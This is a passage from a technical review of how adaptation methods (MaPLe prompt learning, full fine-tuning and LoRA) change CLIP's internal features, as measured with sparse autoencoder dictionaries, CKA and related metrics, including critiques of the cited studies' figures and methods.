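The low-to-high group is the study's closest measure of recruitment, but it is a looser category because a latent outside the top 100 may already have been active on a few patches. In that case, its rise is a large reweighting.

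### Removing latents to test their influence

Comparing the most active latents is useful only if they affect the classification. To test this, Lim and colleagues set chosen latents to zero and replaced the layer 11 activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. With no latents zeroed, the reconstruction lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy only from 68.25% to 64.82%. With all of them zeroed, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

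They then found the latents with the highest counts for each class, and either removed them or kept only them. Removing a class's top latents reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of random latents had little effect until the number became large, and removing latents that are common across the whole dataset also had little effect. The latents that help CLIP distinguish a class from others are therefore often among the most active for that class.

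The results from keeping only the top latents are harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues' description suggests that they chose each test picture's latents by its true class. If so, the reconstruction already carries information about the correct answer. For example, the rest of the network will tend to classify a reconstruction made only of protea latents as a protea.

This problem matters less when comparing CLIP with MaPLe, because both models get the same help. With the same number of latents, MaPLe consistently classified better than CLIP. It made little difference whether the team chose the latents by their counts in CLIP or in MaPLe.

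Lim and colleagues' main example is the king protea. In their conference slides, they report a correlation of 0.99 between the two models' counts for this class. Nearly the same latents are active in both models, but only the adapted model predicts the right label. In similar examples in the paper, the adapted model gets the class right with only the top two latents, while the original model fails with the same two.

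One would expect this from remapping. But the test uses MaPLe's own activation strengths, so moderately reweighting the same latents could also contribute to its advantage.

### Gains with and without recruitment

Datasets start from very different accuracies, so Lim and colleagues measure improvement as the share of the remaining error that adaptation removes:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

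The table covers seven of the 11 datasets, with accuracies for the base classes and the average number of latents per class in each group.

| Dataset | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Error removed (%) | High | High-to-low | Low-to-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.32 → 88.07 | 72.69 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Caltech101 (general objects) | 92.57 → 97.49 | 66.22 | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
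| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.61 → 73.07 | 53.08 | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.12 → 75.17 | 47.03 | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| OxfordPets | 85.41 → 92.04 | 45.44 | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 21.72 → 31.19 | 12.10 | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| StanfordCars | 53.45 → 56.16 | 5.82 | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

MaPLe removed almost three quarters of the error on Flowers102, with only 0.01 low-to-high latents per class, but about 6% on StanfordCars, with 0.12 per class. EuroSAT and DTD, which have the most low-to-high latents, rank third and fourth by improvement.

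The true average latent counts may be about twice as high as reported. EuroSAT has five base classes, so an average over them would be a multiple of 0.2, but 6.90, 0.50 and 4.10 are not. These figures are consistent with dividing by all ten classes, and the counts for flowers, textures and pets also fit division by the total number of classes. Lim and colleagues may have added up the latents for the base classes only and then divided by that total. Correcting for this would hardly change the comparison between datasets. For Flowers102, the figure of 0.01 would mean a single low-to-high latent across all the base classes.

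Over all 11 datasets, the correlation between the share of error removed and the number of low-to-high latents is only 0.28. If improvement is measured in percentage points instead, the correlation rises to 0.63, because EuroSAT and DTD have two of the three largest gains. Without EuroSAT, this second correlation drops to 0.38.

The result also depends on which accuracies are used. Khattak and colleagues reported higher accuracies for the adapted model on every dataset, including 94.07% on EuroSAT. MaPLe removed 86% of the error on EuroSAT by their figures, slightly more than the 85% on Flowers102. Combining their accuracies with Lim and colleagues' latent counts gives a correlation of 0.62.

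These correlations are weak evidence about the general relationship because there are so few datasets and one is an extreme case. The flower result is more informative because the gain was large by any of these measures, with almost no recruitment among the top latents. A large gain therefore doesn't require recruitment, though recruitment could still contribute to the gains on satellite images and textures.

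### The satellite exception

Lim and colleagues report a considerable number of newly active and suppressed concepts only for EuroSAT. For its herbaceous vegetation class, latents specific to the class were in the low-to-high group, and some irrelevant ones were in the high-to-low group. Latents that respond to aerial pictures in general were high in both models. In the slides, the correlation between the two models' counts for this class is 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the king protea.

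The size of the gain for this class is unclear. The paper reports that accuracy on it rose from 42.61% to 73.07%, but these are exactly the figures for all the base classes together, so they were probably given for this class by mistake.

Lim and colleagues describe the case as an initial finding in favour of the rival answer, that adaptation activates additional class-related latents. They leave the possibility that adaptation improves perception to future work. The caption in their slides is less cautious: "Adaptation introduces new concepts". However, these latents were already in the original model's dictionary. CLIP had the concepts but didn't use them much on pictures of vegetation before adaptation.

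The same paper also uses EuroSAT to illustrate remapping. Both models activate similar latents on images of one class, but only MaPLe predicts that class correctly. Both effects can occur together, since more of EuroSAT's top latents stayed high than rose from low to high.

It is also uncertain how much of the gain depends on the recruited latents. With the same ViT-B/16 encoder, Khattak and colleagues report that CoOp, which can't change any image latent, raised accuracy on EuroSAT's base classes from 56.48% to 92.19%, while MaPLe reached 94.07%. Changing only the class vectors could therefore achieve 95% of MaPLe's gain.

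Lim and colleagues' masking results also suggest that MaPLe doesn't rely heavily on recruited latents. If it did, it should do worse when they keep only the latents most active in CLIP, which excludes the recruited ones. They saw no significant difference on any dataset. This evidence is indirect because it rests on comparing curves for different numbers of latents. A direct test would turn off only the recruited latents in the adapted model and measure how much of the 30-point gain disappears.

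Changes in the image encoder may matter more for satellite classes that the model wasn't trained on. On EuroSAT's novel classes, Khattak and colleagues report 54.74% accuracy for CoOp and 73.23% for MaPLe. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason. It describes prompts in both encoders as more robust to differences in spatial resolution, atmospheric conditions and viewing geometry, where prompts in one encoder often underperform.

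But image tokens don't explain the whole gap between CoOp and MaPLe, because CoOp tends to overfit the base classes. When Khattak and colleagues retrained CoOp with the settings of a later text-prompt method, its average accuracy on novel classes across the 11 datasets rose from 63.22% to 70.02%. The new settings alone closed more than half of the gap to MaPLe's 75.14%.

### Effects on the novel classes

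The novel classes are useful for judging recruitment because MaPLe's training did not include pictures of them, so any change in their latents is a side effect of learning the base classes.

In Lim and colleagues' results, accuracy on novel classes fell on four of the 11 datasets, with the largest falls on EuroSAT (from 62.42% to 55.77%) and StanfordCars (from 66.46% to 60.63%). EuroSAT's novel classes had an average of 2.30 low-to-high and 1.00 high-to-low latents, so recruitment and suppression may have contributed to the loss. StanfordCars averaged only 0.16 and 0.12, with 11.10 latents high in both models, so its most active latents stayed largely the same even though accuracy fell.

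The cars may therefore be a case of harmful remapping. Prompts that separate the base car models well can move the class vectors of the novel car models in the wrong direction, even though the image encoder still responds to the same features.

Recruitment doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. On the texture dataset DTD, novel classes had more low-to-high latents than base classes (2.02 against 1.68), but their accuracy rose by only about two points, compared with 22 for the base classes. Much of the recruitment on textures may be a general effect of adding tokens to the encoder rather than a result of learning features for particular classes.

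These drops in accuracy may not be typical of MaPLe. Khattak and colleagues averaged three training runs and found that accuracy on novel classes rose from 64.05% to 73.23% on EuroSAT and fell only slightly, from 74.89% to 74.00%, on StanfordCars. Because the EuroSAT results conflict, accuracy on that dataset in a single evaluation is weak evidence.

### Changes that the counts miss

Counting top latents works well for detecting a latent that suddenly dominates a class, but it can easily miss smaller changes, several of which could be enough to correct a label.

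The fixed threshold hides changes in activation strength. An activation that rises from 0.3 to 3 leaves the count unchanged, while one that rises from 0.19 to 0.21 adds a token. Lim and colleagues report a total activation of 28.3 over about 149 active latents per token during training, or roughly 0.19 each, so the threshold is close to the average strength of an active latent and excludes many weaker activations.

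Features that cover large areas also get higher counts than those that cover small ones. A latent for foliage that is active on 100 patches counts for much more than a latent for a flower's woolly centre that is active on five, even if the centre is what identifies the species. If adaptation recruited a latent for a small but decisive feature, that latent might not reach the top 50.

The grouping can fail to capture even large changes. A latent that drops from about rank 20 to rank 80 leaves the high group without entering the high-to-low group. A latent whose count rises from 60 to 100 patches per picture may be in the high group in both models, although its contribution to the class score could have changed greatly.

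Correlation has a similar weakness. If every count doubled, the correlation between the two models would still be 1. The 0.99 correlation for the king protea shows that the pattern of counts is almost the same, but not that the activations are equally strong.

There is independent evidence that MaPLe changes the image vectors in a useful way. Khattak and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions for three datasets, and the classes were more clearly separated than with methods that leave the image encoder unchanged. Such plots distort distances, so they don't measure the size of the effect. Still, remapping through the class vectors alone can't easily explain them. Reweighting existing latents would fit both the plots and the stable list of top latents.

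### The check for missing directions

The comparison of top latents could look stable even if MaPLe had created a new direction, because CLIP's dictionary would have no latent for it.

To check for this, Lim and colleagues trained a second dictionary on MaPLe itself, after adaptation to ImageNet. They repeated the masking test with all four combinations of dictionary and model and found consistent results. They conclude that the original dictionary is suitable for analysing the adapted model.

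But ImageNet is an easy case. MaPLe raised accuracy on ImageNet's base classes only from 69.88% to 73.80%, with 0.12 low-to-high latents per class. CLIP's dictionary also came from ImageNet photographs. A dictionary could work well for the model adapted to ImageNet and still miss something important in the one adapted to satellite images.

The model in this check was probably also adapted more lightly than is usual for MaPLe. When adapting to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Khattak and colleagues put learned tokens into only the first three layers and trained for two epochs (passes through the training data), instead of nine layers and five epochs. Lim and colleagues say they adapted to ImageNet-1K, and dynamical-inference's *PatchSAE* code repository lists an ImageNet version of MaPLe whose file name ends in "tar-2". Both details fit the two-epoch version.

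The masking test isn't very sensitive to new directions either. It shows that the top latents of each dictionary affect classification, but two dictionaries could produce similar results while differing in many of their less active latents.

A stronger check would be to train the second dictionary on MaPLe after adaptation to EuroSAT, then look for latents with no close match in CLIP's dictionary. This would need another dictionary trained on the original model as a control, because the mismatches in *Beyond SAEs* arose without any adaptation.

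Comparing reconstruction errors would be simpler. If CLIP's dictionary had a much higher FVU on MaPLe's satellite activations than on CLIP's activations for the same pictures, the adapted model would contain something that the dictionary can't represent. Lim and colleagues tabulate reconstruction errors only for dictionaries trained on the original CLIP.

### Where the remapping happens

Even if the latents at layer 11 stay the same, their link to the classes could still change in the one image layer that follows or in CLIP's comparison of the resulting signal with the class vectors.

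MaPLe changes the class vectors through its text-side tokens, which is remapping in the ordinary sense. It can also change the output of layer 12, even though the layer's weights are fixed and even if the patch vectors entering it are identical. Khattak and colleagues stop inserting new learned tokens after layer 9, but the existing ones continue through the remaining layers, so the class token in layer 12 can take in information from them as well as from the patches.

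Lim and colleagues switch the image and text encoders together when they switch between CLIP and MaPLe for classification, so their design can't separate the effects of the two. Testing MaPLe's image encoder with CLIP's class vectors, and CLIP's image encoder with MaPLe's class vectors, would show how much each side contributes.

The closest available evidence comes from Khattak and colleagues, who trained versions with learned tokens in only one encoder. The table gives average accuracies over the 11 datasets.

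| Learned tokens | Base classes (%) | Novel classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| Image encoder only | 80.24 | 73.43 |
| Text encoder only | 81.72 | 73.81 |
| Both, trained independently | 82.15 | 74.07 |
| Both, with image tokens computed from text tokens (MaPLe) | 82.28 | 75.14 |

Text tokens alone achieved about 96% of MaPLe's average gain on the base classes, so changing the class vectors was almost sufficient for these datasets. This result doesn't depend on any dictionary, and it is arguably stronger evidence than the latent counts that existing concepts are enough.

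But image tokens alone achieved 84% of the same gain. The two routes overlap heavily, so either can produce most of the gain without the other. These results can't show how much each contributes when MaPLe uses both.

The version that learns only image tokens raises the same ambiguity about "remapping" as CLIP-Adapter. Its class vectors don't change, so its gain counts as changed activations at the final image vector. The same gain would count as remapping at layer 11 if the latents there stayed the same. PatchSAE can establish, at most, that the adapted model uses existing concepts up to layer 11.

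### Later studies of prompt learning

No independent replication of the MaPLe comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. The original team ran a reproducibility test, training on ImageNet and testing on flowers, according to the notes in dynamical-inference's repository. Repeating the comparison on satellite images or textures would have been more informative, because flowers are the clearest case of remapping in the original results.

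The closest follow-up is Kamiya and colleagues' study of CoOp, which describes class vectors with a dictionary of words. They used the same three groups as Lim and colleagues, but with different bounds. A word is high if it is among a class's ten highest-weighted words, and low if it ranks below 100. The table compares the two studies on four datasets, giving the number of words or latents per class.

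| Dataset | Words high in both | Words low-to-high | Image latents low-to-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.3 | 9.4 | 4.10 |
| DTD | 0.8 | 8.5 | 1.68 |
| Flowers102 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| OxfordPets | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.24 |

The figures for words and latents aren't on the same scale, but in both studies EuroSAT changes most and DTD comes next. The image encoder was frozen in the CoOp study, so the change on EuroSAT can't have come from new visual concepts. Perhaps satellite images and textures are so far from the captions and photographs CLIP handles well that adaptation makes large changes to whatever parts it can alter. CoOp can alter the class vectors, and MaPLe can also alter the image latents.

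Weak dictionaries could produce part of the same pattern. Kamiya and colleagues warn that their vocabulary of common caption words may cover satellite terms poorly. PatchSAE raises a similar concern because it was trained on ImageNet photographs. Lim and colleagues give examples of latents keeping their meaning on other datasets, but these examples come from flowers, pets, food and general objects.

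On Flowers102, almost no image latents moved into the top group, but about six of the ten highest-weighted words for each class were new, which fits remapping well. For the moon orchid, "orchids" kept a high weight, "moon" and "bulb" dropped, and "checkers" and "peel" rose. However, the studies used different adaptation methods and different versions of CLIP, so the two results describe different models.

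Kamiya and colleagues also compared the overall change in word weights with the gain in accuracy. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and grows as they differ. Over the 11 datasets, the correlation between this divergence and the gain was 0.64 (p = 0.035). They call this result exploratory because EuroSAT is an extreme point that strongly affects it. The correlations for MaPLe have the same problem.

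Unlike Lim and colleagues, they didn't remove concepts to see whether predictions changed. Their word weights describe the class vectors after training, and it is unknown whether "checkers" helps CoOp recognise a moon orchid or is only a by-product of fitting a vector with hundreds of words.

Another approach is to limit such changes during training. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) builds a fixed reference vector for each class from a bank of concepts, then trains the prompts to keep each class vector close in angle to its reference. The method trains only text-side tokens, so it constrains the remapping and leaves the image latents unchanged.

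All these methods keep CLIP's weights frozen. Lim and colleagues chose a prompt-based method because frozen weights would let them use one dictionary for both models. They left full fine-tuning to future work.

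## Full fine-tuning and low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the original dictionary then fits much less well. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues found that after standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, the dictionary reconstructed the image vectors worse than a constant guess would, and most of the latents active on a photograph were different. They conclude that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the model's semantic concepts.

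The image vectors clearly changed a great deal. The claim about concepts is much less certain, because the latents of a dictionary that no longer fits a model are poor evidence of what the model represents.

### Measuring the drift

Morelli and colleagues used ViT-B/16, the same version of CLIP that Lim and colleagues used. They trained the whole image encoder and a linear classifier for ten epochs on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs. They built their dictionary from the original model's final image vectors for the same photographs. It has 2,048 latents and keeps the 16 strongest on each image. They applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned model and compared the two models on ImageNet's test photographs.

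One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), doesn't need a dictionary. It tests whether two models agree about which photographs resemble each other. For each model, subtract the average image vector from all the others. Then let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vectors for photographs $i$ and $j$ in the original model, and $L_{ij}$ the same product in the adapted one. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of numbers:

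$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means both models arrange the photographs the same way relative to one another. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or scaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change CKA.

The other two measures are the dictionary's FVU on the adapted model's vectors and the feature overlap with the original model. The table also covers two ways to limit the drift. WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones after training. The L2 penalty discourages changes to the image vectors by adding $\lambda \lVert z' - z \rVert_2^2$ to the training loss.

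| Model | CKA with original | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Because CKA ignores rotations of the whole space, the drop to 0.40 shows that fine-tuning did more than rotate all the image vectors together. But CKA also falls when fine-tuning stretches existing directions by different amounts, so the drop doesn't show that the model learned new ones. If image vectors varied equally along 100 independent directions and fine-tuning stretched ten of them to five times their original scale, CKA would drop to 0.43, although the model would only have reweighted what it already represented. Fine-tuning for classification probably does something similar, since it rewards larger differences between classes.

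Averaging the two models' weights, as WiSE-FT does, restored much more of the original arrangement than averaging their image vectors. WiSE-FT's vectors had a CKA of 0.83 with the original model and 0.59 with the fine-tuned one. When Morelli and colleagues instead averaged the two models' vectors for each photograph, the figures were 0.67 and 0.82. Even with WiSE-FT, the dictionary still left 65% of the variance unexplained.

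### How a dictionary can do worse than a constant

FVU exceeds 1 when the reconstruction error is larger than the variance of the data:

$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - \hat{z}_i \rVert_2^2 \;>\; \sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert_2^2.$$

This is a demanding comparison, because $\bar{z}$ is the mean of the fine-tuned model's own vectors, while the dictionary comes from the original model.

A shift in the mean alone could therefore produce the result. If the variance is 1, the dictionary's error on the original model is 0.22. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector, with a squared length of 1.06, to every image vector, and the dictionary can't reconstruct any of it. Other things being equal, the error rises to 1.28 while the variance stays at 1. The FVU is 1.28, even though the image vectors differ from one another exactly as before.

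This can't be the whole explanation, because CKA subtracts the mean and still fell sharply, but it could account for much of the FVU. Subtracting each model's own mean before applying a dictionary would show how much, but Morelli and colleagues don't report such a test. A uniform change in length would not raise the FVU, at least for the autoencoder as they define it, because it has no offset terms and so its output grows in proportion to its input.

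They also describe an FVU above 1 as worse than a zero-vector baseline, but their formula compares the dictionary with guessing the mean. Guessing zero is worse than guessing the mean whenever the mean isn't zero, so a dictionary with an FVU above 1 may still do better than a zero vector.

Other evidence suggests that the original concepts were still usable. Morelli and colleagues cite another team's finding that standard fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered average accuracy on four other datasets only from 86.7% to 83.1%, with CLIP's original text vectors as the classifier. A model that had lost 80% of its concepts would presumably have scored much lower.

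### How many latents stayed active

Their appendix seems to define feature overlap as the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. Each model has 16 active latents per image, so if they share $s$ of them, the overlap is

$$\frac{s}{32 - s}.$$

An overlap of 0.19 then corresponds to about 5 shared latents out of 16. The main text instead describes overlap as the percentage of the original model's latents that survive, which would mean about 3 out of 16. The claim that 80% of concepts disappear fits only the second reading, because about 68% of the original latents disappear under the first.

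Both numbers are well above chance. Two random sets of 16 latents from a dictionary of 2,048 would share 0.125 latents on average. The real chance level is higher because some latents are active on many photographs. Comparing the original model's latents on unrelated photographs would give a better baseline.

The larger problem is that a Top-16 autoencoder always returns 16 latents, however badly they fit. With an FVU of 1.28, the latents active on a fine-tuned vector may describe it poorly. A change in which latents are active therefore doesn't prove that the model lost or gained a concept. An existing concept may have moved to a rotated direction that the dictionary doesn't capture.

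Overlap is more informative for the model with the L2 penalty because the dictionary still described that model's vectors well, with an FVU of 0.23, almost the same as the original's. The overlap of 0.67 means that about 13 latents per photograph were shared under the first definition and 11 under the second, so about three to five changed even though CKA stayed at 1.00 to two decimal places.

Some of these changes may be recruitment. Others may be trivial, because a tiny change in strength can swap the ranks of the sixteenth and seventeenth latents. Measuring how much the top latents overlap between two slightly different crops of the same photograph in the original model would show how often such swaps happen without adaptation.

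The L2 result also shows that the large drift wasn't necessary for ImageNet classification, since this model's accuracy was no lower than after standard fine-tuning.

### Why prompt learning looks so different

Lim and colleagues found that MaPLe left the top latents nearly unchanged, whereas Morelli and colleagues found that fine-tuning replaced most of them. The choice of images can't explain this apparent contradiction, since both studies include ImageNet, but the studies differ in almost every other respect.

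| | MaPLe study | Fine-tuning study |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Added tokens; CLIP's weights stay fixed | Every weight in the image encoder, plus a new classifier |
| Training data | A few photographs per class | The full ImageNet training set |
| Where the dictionary applies | Every token after layer 11 | The final image vector |
| Dictionary size | 49,152 latents, about 149 active per token | 2,048 latents, 16 active per image |
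| What counts as a change | A latent's class-level count moves between the top 50 and below the top 100 | A latent enters or leaves an image's top 16 |

The method and the amount of data are both reasons to expect a real difference. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and ten epochs on 1.3 million photographs allow far more change than a few examples per class.

The remaining differences would make fine-tuning look more disruptive even if both methods changed the model equally. Feature overlap counts every swap around the cut-off, while the MaPLe comparison does not count latents that move moderately. For the model with the L2 penalty, feature overlap suggests that up to a third of the latents on each photograph changed, but many of those swaps might not have counted as changes in the MaPLe study.

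The choice of layer matters even more. Fine-tuning trains the classifier together with the encoder, so the ambiguity described for CLIP-Adapter applies here too. If training multiplies every final image vector by an invertible matrix, the class vectors can compensate and leave every score unchanged. The dictionary's FVU could still rise above 1, and CKA would fall too unless the matrix only rotates or uniformly scales the vectors. Fine-tuning could produce this effect by changing only CLIP's final projection, and a dictionary at layer 11 would then show no change.

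So the results don't conflict, and neither can be used to predict what the other team's method would have measured. The obvious experiment is to apply Lim and colleagues' layer 11 dictionary to the fine-tuned encoder, and the 2,048-latent dictionary to MaPLe's final vectors. No published study seems to have done this.

### Distortion and forgetting

Researchers had evidence that fine-tuning damages pretrained features before they used dictionaries to study it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten benchmarks, using CLIP and other pretrained models. Fine-tuning was more accurate on test images similar to the training images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from a different distribution (59% against 66%).

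They explain this with a simple two-layer linear model that predicts $v^{\top} B x$ for an input $x$. The matrix $B$ computes the features, and the head $v$ combines them. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\, v\,(X B^{\top} v - Y)^{\top} X.$$

If a direction $u$ never occurs in the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$ and gradient updates don't change $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of other inputs unchanged. The head adapts to the changed features and then performs badly on the unchanged ones.

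For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained model computes a single feature, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. Linear probing can only rescale the feature, so it learns to multiply by 2 and gets every input right. Fine-tuning might instead change the feature to $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and set the head to 1. This also fits the training data perfectly, but when $x_2$ is not zero, the model adds only half of it to the output.

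Kumar and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning changed features more on images like the training data than on others. In the dictionary result, Morelli and colleagues both fine-tuned and measured drift on ImageNet, where the theory predicts the most change. The FVU on other kinds of images could be well below 1.28, which would fit the small loss of accuracy on other datasets.

The size of the distortion also depends on how training starts. A randomly initialised head is wrong at first, and the encoder changes to compensate. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then fine-tuned everything, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was also 1 point higher on familiar images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones. As with the L2 penalty, this suggests that much of the change in ordinary fine-tuning is unnecessary.

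Distorted features may still contain the original information. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, looked for actual losses, which they call concept forgetting. They point out that zero-shot accuracy is a misleading test. If fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, its vectors may no longer line up with the text vectors, even when they still separate the classes perfectly well. So they trained a fresh linear classifier on the image vectors before and after fine-tuning, and measured the change in its accuracy on datasets that weren't part of the fine-tuning:

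$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LP}} = \text{linear-probe accuracy after} - \text{linear-probe accuracy before}.$$

A negative value means information about those classes has become harder to extract. When CLIP was fine-tuned on EuroSAT with six different methods, the value was negative for every method on every other dataset, except on the texture benchmark DTD with a method that trains the head first and penalises changes to the weights.

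This is better evidence of suppression than the collapse of a fixed dictionary, because a linear probe can find information that has moved to new directions. It still doesn't identify which concepts the model lost, and the probe can miss information that a non-linear classifier could recover.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by penalising changes to the features. Preserving only the last layer's features wasn't effective, so they penalised changes at several layers. That seems to conflict with the L2 result, where a penalty on the final vector alone kept CKA at 1.00. The training data may explain the difference, because a penalty only preserves features on the images used in training. ImageNet covers a thousand kinds of object, whereas EuroSAT covers ten kinds of land use, so a model fine-tuned on EuroSAT could keep its satellite features and still change its features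 for cars.

### Low-rank updates compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA limits how each weight matrix can change, so one might expect it to preserve more of the original model. Xia tested this with 80 training runs of CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT and OxfordPets. The runs cover full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA at the same four learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with five random seeds each. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and comparisons often use different rates for the two methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of step size.

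After each run, Xia tested what the model had retained by measuring its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 everyday classes. The original CLIP scored 60.22%. The table gives averages over all learning rates and seeds. Its last column shows the change in attention entropy, which measures how widely the class token spreads its attention over the image patches.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on the dataset (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Change in attention entropy (%) |
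|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 98.96 | 11.28 | −0.47 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.59 | 45.13 | +1.18 |
| OxfordPets | Full fine-tuning | 88.94 | 8.54 | −2.32 |
| OxfordPets | LoRA | 70.76 | 58.01 | −0.33 |

LoRA retained far more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning, but the OxfordPets averages exaggerate its advantage. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA had hardly learned the task, reaching only 19.13% accuracy on pets, and a model that has barely changed would be expected to keep its old abilities.

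Comparing each method's best run is fairer. At the highest learning rate, LoRA reached 91.91% on pets and kept 51.91% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning at its best setting reached 91.20% on pets but kept only 5.01% on CIFAR-100. So LoRA still retains more when both methods learn the new task about equally well. On EuroSAT, LoRA reached 98.83% at the highest learning rate and again retained much more than full fine-tuning.

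Xia's test uses CLIP's text vectors, so accuracy can collapse because the image vectors no longer line up with the text, a weakness Mukhoti and colleagues identified. These results therefore don't establish that full fine-tuning destroyed the concepts needed for CIFAR-100. A linear probe on the same models would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from lost concepts rather than this misalignment.

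Most of the structural measures show less change with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In a supporting analysis on EuroSAT, CKA with the original model, averaged over layers, was 0.694 for full fine-tuning and 0.815 for LoRA. These values aren't comparable with the 0.40 for ImageNet, which was measured only on the final vector of a different version of CLIP. Attention changed most in the later layers. On OxfordPets at the highest learning rate, attention entropy in layer 12 fell by 20.29% with full fine-tuning and 11.53% with LoRA. If latents follow the same pattern, a dictionary at layer 11 would miss some of the largest changes.

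Models that kept broader attention tended to keep more zero-shot accuracy, with correlations of 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on OxfordPets. Xia treats attention as describing the change, not causing it. Some of the correlation may reflect the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The study doesn't measure latents, so it can't show whether LoRA preserves concepts better or just keeps them in their original directions.

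### Whether low-rank updates add new directions

No study published by early October 2026 seems to have applied a dictionary to a vision encoder before and after LoRA. The available evidence is indirect and comes from accuracy, weight matrices and language models.

LoRA can make information available that a linear classifier couldn't extract from the original encoder. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) tested DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text, on finding targets in sonar images. A linear probe on the frozen encoder scored 0.300 on a scale where 1 is perfect, worse than a small network trained from scratch. LoRA raised the score to 0.679. The gain could come from new directions, but it could also come from recruiting or recombining existing latents in earlier layers.

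An experiment with an untrained encoder suggests that LoRA depends on existing features. In *3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026), rank-8 updates to the attention layers of a randomly initialised encoder left every test result at chance, while full fine-tuning did better. Random weights are an extreme case, since a pretrained encoder gives LoRA many more features to adapt. Rank can also limit accuracy in a pretrained model. *RandLoRA* (2025) compared updates to CLIP on 22 datasets and found that higher-rank updates did better with the same number of trained parameters.

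The most direct evidence of novelty concerns the weights. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these directions before and after adapting two families of language model. After LoRA, some of the highest-ranked directions had little similarity to any original one. They call these intruder dimensions, and define them as singular vectors $y_j$ for which

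$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the original singular vectors and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the top ten directions of each matrix. In one model, they also disappeared from LoRA when the rank was as high as 2,048.

This seems to be the opposite of the CLIP result, where full fine-tuning changed the model more. But Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. When they scaled down the intruder dimensions, the models recovered much of what they had forgotten and lost little accuracy on the new task. LoRA's damage may therefore be smaller overall but concentrated in a few directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) adds that an intruder appears only when the update to a layer exceeds a certain strength. Layers predicted to be above their threshold showed up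 to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it.

An intruder dimension is not necessarily a new concept. The singular vectors of a square matrix with 768 rows form a complete set of axes, so any direction is a combination of them. A direction that combines all 768 equally has a cosine of only 0.036 with each, so it would count as an intruder even though it lies within the original space. Shuttleworth and colleagues acknowledge this. *VeFA* (2025) avoids part of the problem by comparing whole subspaces instead of individual vectors. But a direction in a weight matrix describes how the model transforms activations, and it may not correspond to any single latent.

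The nearest dictionary study of LoRA is also about a language model. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) adapted Google's Gemma-2-9B using LoRA with ranks from 4 to 32 and recorded the difference between the adapted and original activations on the same text. When dictionaries trained on the original model were used to reconstruct this difference, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference at every layer and rank. For new dictionaries trained on the differences, the error was 0.34 to 0.65 times that size. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA uses partly distinct structure that the original dictionaries don't fully capture.

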